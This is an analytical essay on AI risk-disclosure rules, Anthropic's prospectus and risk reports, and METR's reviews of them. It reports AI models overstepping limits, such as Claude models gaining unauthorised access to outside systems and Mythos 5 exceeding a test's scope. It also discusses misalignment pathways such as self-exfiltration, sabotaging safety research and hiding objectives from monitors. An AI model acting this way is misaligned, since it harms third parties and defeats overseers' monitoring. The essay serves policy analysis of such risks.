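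Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the AI Act still applies to them. Under EU guidance quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that don't sign are expected to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. They can also expect more requests for information. This resembles "comply or explain", except that an explanation does not exempt a company from the duty to comply.

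Signatories start by identifying their models' systemic risks. Four are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk on the list, the signatory must then develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", whose number and level of detail must also be appropriate. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that the scenarios describe how the risk could materialise.

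The European code's scenario measure is one sentence long, and it specifies the subjects of the scenarios but not their severity. New Zealand, by contrast, requires companies to consider futures with 1.5°C of warming and with at least 3°C, so they cannot leave out the severe one. Under the European code, a developer could describe a loss of control in which staff notice a misbehaving model within the hour and switch it off. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, could object that such a mild scenario is not appropriate, but the measure contains no fixed standard for it to cite.

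METR has published a template with sample wording that developers can adapt for their own scenarios and risk tiers. One tier describes a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A template saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also makes boilerplate easier to write. If several developers copied the same scenario, they would all miss the same dangers, much as banks that relied on the NGFS scenarios shared the errors in the NGFS damage function.

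### From a scenario to an estimate

The code then requires signatories to use their scenarios, which many climate disclosure rules do not require. Signatories must build on the scenarios to model each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, and take into account model tests and outside information such as expert interviews, past incidents and forecasts. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm.

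For example, a developer might worry that criminals will use its model to shut down hospital networks. It might assume that 200 groups will try in a year, that 5% of them will get past the safeguards, and that the model raises those groups' chance of success from 10% to 40%. The model would then cause 200 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 3 extra shutdowns a year, or 12 if 20% of the groups got past the safeguards.

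The numbers are rough, but a reader can see that the result depends heavily on the safeguards and can ask why the developer chose 5%. The code does not require this much detail, and accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" as well as numerical ranges. A developer could model a risk thoroughly but report it in a form that gives the AI Office little to question, much as British companies could comply with climate disclosure rules by publishing an analysis that contained no numbers.

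### Who decides what is acceptable

Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. It first divides each main risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers, and it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, or people evade its safeguards.

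In its framework, the developer must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must state its assumptions. This is the most forward-looking part of the code and would help a government prepare.

If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed. It must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. New Zealand's climate law, by contrast, lets a company report a serious risk and do nothing about it. The weak point in the European approach is that each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, although it must justify that limit to the AI Office.

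### The report to the AI Office

Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report contains a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the results of the risk modelling, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and the test results. It also outlines how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The list of required contents does not expressly include the scenarios, but the AI Office could hardly make sense of the modelling results without them.

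Two requirements go further than most climate disclosure rules. One requires the developer to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification "would no longer hold". This is close to a reverse stress test, since the developer has to imagine that the justification has failed and work out why. For example, it might fail if someone steals the model, or if outside developers give the model tools it lacked during testing.

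The developer must also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office requests them. Officials can use these samples to check some of the substance. For example, the samples might reveal that a model failed a hacking test only because the testers had set up its tools badly, which the overall score would not show.

The public sees much less. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must publish summaries with "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and safeguards. But METR notes that a signatory has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could argue that publication would not help, and the scenarios might never become public in any form.

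The table compares the four regimes. The European penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, because the code itself is voluntary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Scenarios required | No | No, but the state can make further reporting rules | No | Yes, for each identified systemic risk |
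| Main reader | Public; state disaster agency for internal use | Public; financial services department for internal use | Public; state emergency agency for internal use | AI Office |
| Publication | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
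| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of procedures | Independent evaluators test most new models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

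### Compliance in the first year

These laws have so far produced little public evidence of how well developers comply. California's first official reports, due from January 2027, will contain anonymised totals of safety incidents and whistleblower complaints. They do not have to assess whether developers' frameworks are specific or their risk assessments are good. New York's first annual report is due in 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement also begins.

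Many of the documents would also exist without the laws. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was neither consistent nor sufficient. AI Frontiers reported at the time of the European code that several companies had no framework and that many published model cards left out safety tests. A company's first framework, published in 2026, is therefore better evidence that the laws had an effect than another system card from a company that already published them.

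The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' frameworks from before SB 53 took effect, including xAI's from August 2025, with the European measures on identifying risks and writing scenarios. This comparison is a useful baseline, and researchers could repeat it in 2027. They would need to judge quality as well as length, because New Zealand's climate reports grew much longer under its mandate without clearly improving. For now, the best way to judge the value of a developer's risk assessment is to have outsiders examine it closely, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report in October 2026.

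The AI Office has been able to enforce the European rules only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to know how strictly it will read the model reports or what it will accept as an "appropriate" scenario. The reports are also confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a developer has filed a thorough analysis or boilerplate.

### What Congress could change

Congress could replace much of the state system. President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the White House has called on Congress to override them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the state duties remain unless a court blocks them or Congress acts. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

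How much a federal law would change depends largely on which state rules it overrode. If it overrode only the states' reporting rules, developers would file one set of documents instead of several, as European companies wanted for climate reporting. If it overrode every state rule on catastrophic risk without requiring audits of its own, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit took place. The Illinois Act provides for a milder outcome by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only one that also requires independent audits.

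Congress could also decide when officials may stop a model. If officials had to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, they would struggle to do so when the danger depends on what a model might do next year.

Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

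## AI risk in company reports to investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their main risks every year in a filing called a 10-K. No AI law applies to these filings, but many companies have added AI to their list of risks. The filings show what companies write about AI risk when their only duty is to investors.

### Many mentions, few details

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. Software picked out every sentence with a term such as "machine learning" or "chatbot", about 50,700 in total. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

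In 2024, companies wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences about AI risk. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of them may fear what competitors or criminals will do with AI. Others may have added a sentence because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about.

Two of the researchers read 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology companies, to find out which risks the companies meant. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulation, and eight on competition. It had five on harms to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy. None of the 50 companies discussed dangerous AI capabilities, harm from several AI systems interacting, or job losses. Alphabet's filing omitted dangerous capabilities even though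 its subsidiary Google had published a safety framework on them in 2024.

Much of the text was boilerplate. Meta, for example, told investors that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and that it could not be sure AI would improve its products or profits. Any of the other nine technology companies could have published the same statement. A few companies were more concrete. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, said that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns could fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

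The growth figures are reliable because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 keyword matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI. The finding about boilerplate is less certain because it comes from reading 50 companies' filings, and the researchers did not measure how much of the text was generic.

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Partnership on AI, 2025) examined reporting by 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies from other industries. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. The review included sustainability reports and standalone AI reports, where a company might discuss harm to other people more freely. It found that 84% of companies mentioned the risk of breaking laws or being sued over technology, but only three of the 50 mentioned effects on national or global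 security. Companies often listed a risk such as bias without giving its likelihood, severity or effect on the business.

Some of the companies also published test results for particular models in model or system cards. Their formal reports sometimes referred to these cards but left out the findings. An investor who read only the annual report would not learn that a model had done badly on a safety test.

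### The TCFD's headings without its scenarios

Partnership on AI then drafted guidance to improve this reporting, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), and published it for testing in July. The draft has four headings: governance; strategy; impact, risk and opportunity management; and metrics and targets. These are the TCFD's headings, with the third widened to cover effects on other people. The guidance is voluntary and is meant to help companies apply existing standards, including IFRS S1, the general companion to the climate standard IFRS S2.

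The draft is broader than the TCFD's advice because, like the European Union's standards, it covers a company's effects on people, society and the environment as well as risks to its cash flow. It also suggests that companies rank harms by how many people they affect, how severe they are, and whether the victims could be restored to their previous state. A company that applied those tests honestly would put mass casualties near the top of its list.

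However, the draft does not include scenario analysis. The TCFD's strategy section ends with the company's resilience under different climate scenarios, but the equivalent section in the draft ends with the views of stakeholders. Under the draft, companies should consider the short, medium and long term, but they do not have to describe a particular future or explain how they would fare in it.

The draft also does not mention catastrophic risk, biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The nearest items are "unknown risks" and business relationships that affect national or global security. The omission is understandable because the guidance is for every kind of company, and a supermarket that uses AI to forecast demand has nothing useful to report about biological weapons. But a frontier developer could follow all of the recommendations and write only about bias, privacy and electricity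 use. Several British companies similarly left the high-warming scenario out of their climate analysis.

### A proposal that leaves out superintelligence

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), published by the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, proposes using securities law to make AI reporting compulsory. The SEC would treat AI much as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. Listed companies must report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and describe how they manage cyber risk in their annual 10-K. Under the proposal, they would do the same for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or an error that forces a company to compensate many customers.

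Companies already use the 8-K to report AI news, mostly good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks from November 2022 to September 2025, and a language model classified about two thirds of those with enough text as positive. A separate item for AI incidents would at least make it harder for companies to report partnerships and leave out failures.

They believe the cyber rule has worked, because companies report incidents faster and in a form that is easier to compare. The evidence on quality is less clear. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after earlier SEC guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether they wrote anything more useful. New Zealand's climate reports had the same problem.

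The proposal deliberately excludes speculative catastrophe. A companion article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), contrasts two accounts of AI risk. In one, a superintelligent system escapes human control. In the other, companies competing for profit and market share release products too early and hide their debts and dependencies. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that only the second belongs in corporate filings. They want companies to report how AI has affected their operations, customers and earnings, because investors and courts already know how to judge such claims. They think a rule based on what a model might be able to do would reward hype.

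This exclusion is practical because the SEC can check the records left by an outage or a wave of refunds, whereas nobody can audit a story about superintelligence. But the legal test that the proposal relies on doesn't support excluding such scenarios entirely. American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against the size of its effect, so a small chance of an event that would destroy the company could easily qualify. Competition and loss of control are also not really rival explanations, since a developer rushing to beat its competitors may skip the test that would have revealed a dangerous model.

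The proposal also would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, because both were private and did not have to file 10-Ks. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to make it harder for companies to raise billions while staying private. Anthropic then chose to go public, and its filing covered the kind of catastrophe that Strauss and O'Reilly had wanted to leave out.

### What Anthropic told investors

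Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers.

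Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more detailed passages about the company's own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could therefore undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

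These passages are far more specific than Meta's. They describe how harm could start inside the company and why staff might miss it, and only another frontier developer could use the same wording. But they fall well short of a scenario. Those quoted in press coverage don't give a probability, a sequence of events or an account of which safeguards would have to fail. Nolan reports a more definite statement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

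Anthropic can be more specific when it writes for other readers. Two months earlier, it had published a 186-page risk report on three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the report's treatment of the first danger as a formal model of how the risk arises.

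Readers disagreed about the tone of the prospectus. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, complained in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Both judgements are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders have said in public.

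A list of risks also doesn't show how they conflict. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also told investors that AI's growing part in its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The list therefore includes both the risk of going too slowly and the risk of going too fast. In a scenario analysis, Anthropic would have to consider these risks together, for instance by describing a future in which its safety tests stop working a few months before a competitor's next release. Investors could then see which risk the company would accept.

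### Who bears the loss

Anthropic's IPO prospectus had to cover risks to the value of its shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus lists job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as possible costs to Anthropic. It also lists the company's openness about danger, because opponents could use its public statements against it in court.

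Shareholders can lose far less from a disaster than society does. As a rough example, suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. American regulators have typically valued preventing one death at around $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $10 trillion, but shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion. A precaution that halves the risk lowers the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth at most $5 billion to shareholders and about $50 billion to society. If it costs $20 billion, managers who consider only the share price will not pay for it.

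The company would probably still have to mention the disaster, since a 1% chance of losing everything matters to an investor. But it would have no reason to distinguish between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills a hundred million, because shareholders would lose their entire investment either way.

The usual reply is that harming others also hurts the company, through lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation. Partnership on AI makes a version of this argument in its review and its draft, and there is good evidence for it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses without an upper limit. State laws on catastrophic risk set their threshold at $1 billion in property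 damage. A company of Anthropic's size could pay for a disaster just above that threshold, so its shareholders would have good reason to want to prevent it.

The reply is weaker for larger disasters, because victims bear any losses beyond what the developer and its insurers can pay. Anthropic itself warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Proving in court which model caused the harm may also take years.

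Reputational damage is different because it spreads to competitors. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not to blame. This gives every developer a reason to care about the others' safety. But a careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage it causes, and the rest falls on careful developers that could not have prevented the accident.

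The reply fails completely for human extinction. Investors who expect a company to go bankrupt can sell its shares and buy something else, but selling gains them nothing if they expect extinction, which would make every other investment worthless too. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares despite the warning, and the price rose 17% on the first day. This is weak evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because they could have fully believed the warning and still bought.

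As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Chakravorti notes that Delaware law also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served those people, and that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than the results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to people other than shareholders, and whether the people who check an AI system's work have the time and authority to overrule it.

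The proposal focuses on the right people, but it draws on a register of AI harms that Chakravorti helped to create, and most of his examples have already happened and involve other organisations' systems. One is a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people. A statement modelled on such a register would inform the public about harms that have already occurred and been recorded, so it would not cover a first catastrophe.

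## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. A risk report is a document in which a developer estimates the severe risks from its models and explains its reasoning. This one covers catastrophes that have never happened, so it is more like a scenario disclosure than a register of past harms is. In October METR reviewed the section on misaligned models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk about right, but it found the argument too weak to justify much confidence.

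### Eight ways a model could do harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation as of 15 July 2026. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Cyberattacks are not among the report's three main dangers, although state laws count them as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz calls that omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

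The misalignment section concerns harm that a model does on purpose. A model could:

- do slightly worse work across a large amount of safety research;
- undermine particular safety research projects;
- plant weaknesses in code that later misaligned models could use;
- corrupt the training data of later models;
- copy itself out of the company and operate on its own;
- keep running inside the company without permission;
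- undermine research at other large AI developers;
- undermine decisions in major governments.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on each pathway. The August report has about forty pages on eight general claims and about two on the individual pathways. Most of its evidence therefore concerns how misaligned the models could be, rather than what they might do as a result.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear in so many situations that testing should reveal it, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

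probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has context-dependent misalignment, that this misalignment would cause a catastrophe 2% of the time if nobody intervened, and that monitoring prevents 80% of those catastrophes. The risk is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.04%. If monitoring prevents only 50%, the risk rises to 0.1%. But if the model is also good at hiding what it does, the misalignment might cause a catastrophe 30% of the time without intervention, and monitoring might prevent only 10% of those catastrophes. The risk is then 2.7%, almost 70 times the original figure.

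This is why Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is so important. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them.

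Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It is less sure about context-dependent misalignment, and Mowshowitz found its arguments on that weak. Such a model could behave badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case more testing would not help much.

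The remaining protection is detection. Anthropic argues that, for most kinds of sabotage, a model would have to plan so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. The argument is more convincing for a model that repeatedly plots to copy itself than for one that puts less effort into safety research, because the latter might never write down a plan.

Anthropic thought these claims would support a rating of "very low", the same as in February, but settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's review also raises the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may train its models to do well on those measurements. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of its own safety.

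### Why METR agreed but was not reassured

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in the review's wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

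The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That conclusion could soon be outdated, because a model's successor may not have the same limits. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

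Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious objection, because a method that would probably give a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's methods would give a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. The report should then make that reader only about 84% sure.

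The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the example above, weaker monitoring raised the risk from 0.04% to 0.1%, a large increase that still left the risk small. That may be why the reviewers still agreed with the rating, since they had relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities.

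Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, because details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But the public version gave readers too favourable an impression, and they had no way to discover this. New Zealand's regulator read only published climate statements, so it could not have found a similar omission either.

### What the monitoring missed

The public got some evidence of its own that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

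Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Representative Casar, Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. So Anthropic had not noticed the incidents by 15 July, the date its risk report covers. The search also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which had happened in January, while assembling material for METR in August.

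The models went unnoticed for months without needing any covert capabilities, even though the transcripts had recorded everything. Anthropic's argument depends on misbehaviour leaving traces and on a person or automated system looking at them in time. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident as serious. This result is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but not about how quickly the company would notice one.

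In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Like the models in the other incidents, Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

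Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault requires an intent to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz had objected that the risk report concentrates on intentional harm and neglects damage that a model causes while pursuing something else. The incidents support that objection, although none was close to catastrophic.

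### More access, less published evidence

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

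The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. In a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic says that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

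| METR's review | What METR used | Level of risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research, February report | The report, some non-public material and METR's own tests | Agreed that it was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Best guess was that it was low | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
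| November: automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Agreed that it was low | The models may have crossed the early-warning threshold |

METR had much better access for the November review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, said the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The update is Anthropic's broadest answer to doubts about its reports, though it does not address the October criticisms one by one. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

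Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

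*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view, partly so that they can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, before the November assessment. Readers of that assessment have to take much more on trust because some of the evidence is redacted. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

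### What other developers publish

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are mostly about capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" levels for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets thresholds for the capabilities involved. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is closer to a reverse stress test, because it starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them.

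These documents explain how a company intends to assess its models. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses particular models and defends its conclusions at length, which gives outsiders more to dispute. A threshold can still have more effect than a long argument. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

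Companies' own documents are hard to compare because each company chooses which dangers to cover and how to describe them. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), avoided this problem by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the same danger, AI agents running inside the company without authorisation. This gives AI developers' results some of the comparability that a reference scenario gives banks' results.

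### Judged as a climate regulator would judge it

New Zealand's regulator complained of risk lists that could apply to anyone in an industry. Anthropic's eight pathways partly share this fault, since any frontier developer could copy them, but much of the evidence is about Anthropic's own models and mistakes. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then gave itself a worse rating for this kind of risk than it had in February. Some New Zealand companies, by contrast, referred readers to the previous year's scenario analysis.

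The report does better on severity than the British companies that left out the hot-house scenario, because its pathways include sabotage of other developers and of governments. But it mostly argues that these outcomes are unlikely, without working through what would happen if one began. A stress test would assume that the first claim is false and that a model has been quietly weakening safety research for six months. Anthropic would then have to explain who would notice, which past results it could still trust, and whether it could keep using the model. The report also covers only existing models, so it does not describe what the risk might be a year later.

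It is harder to judge whether the report affected Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic says in the report that it has no current plans to release Model 2 outside the company, but Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is specialised for internal work. Cotra notes that Anthropic has reported slowing some of its training to improve safety, but the slowdown followed the summer's incidents. Those incidents may have influenced the company more than its 186 pages of analysis did.

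Unlike most climate reporters, Anthropic has thresholds that are supposed to trigger action. But it writes those thresholds itself, and it had reworded the ones for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the February report. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that Anthropic's safety framework no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A company may need to correct a badly written threshold, but METR's November finding shows that Anthropic and its reviewer could look at the same models and disagree about whether a threshold had already been crossed.

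## Choices in designing a scenario duty for AI developers

Anthropic decided for itself which dangers its risk report would cover, how to assess them and which evidence to publish. A legislature requiring scenario analyses from every frontier developer would have to settle some of those questions in law. The climate cases show how different answers tend to go wrong, but AI differs from climate change in ways that alter several of the choices.

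### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

New Zealand's climate law initially covered more than 160 organisations, while the chairs who drafted the European AI code expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. A regulator with so few reports can read each one in full and question the people who wrote it. It also has more reason to do so than a climate regulator does, because a single developer could cause a catastrophe, whereas no single port or bank can cause climate change.

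Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer, which is why AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) suggests that developers learn from environmental risk management. But developers also control part of the risk, since they can decide not to release a model, whereas a port company cannot stop the sea from rising. A law can therefore require developers to explain how they would prevent a scenario, while climate disclosures mostly cover how companies would cope with one.

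AI Frontiers also points out that many AI risks involve an adversary. A criminal group could use a developer's report to find its weakest safeguard, whereas a port can disclose the lowest part of its quay without increasing the risk from storms.

There is no agreed way to estimate the losses from an AI catastrophe. Climate damage functions are unreliable, but economists can test them against past weather and economic output. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no comparable check for AI, because the catastrophes have not happened. The European code calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but people in the field have not agreed on what those are.

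AI models also change much faster than the climate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An annual report could easily miss that whole period.

### A useless entry and a useful one

Suppose an invented developer, Tarn AI, keeps a version of its best model without the usual safety filters, so that staff and contractors can test what the model is capable of. Tarn has to report what might happen if someone stole it. It could write:

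> Unauthorised access to our models could have serious consequences. We maintain robust, layered security controls and monitor emerging threats closely.

Any developer could publish this. A reader cannot tell how a theft might happen, whether the controls work, or what would make Tarn change them.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what a whole safety framework might look like for a hypothetical developer. For a single scenario, Tarn could use a simple version of the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), developed at the research group SaferAI. The method involves estimating how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it would do.

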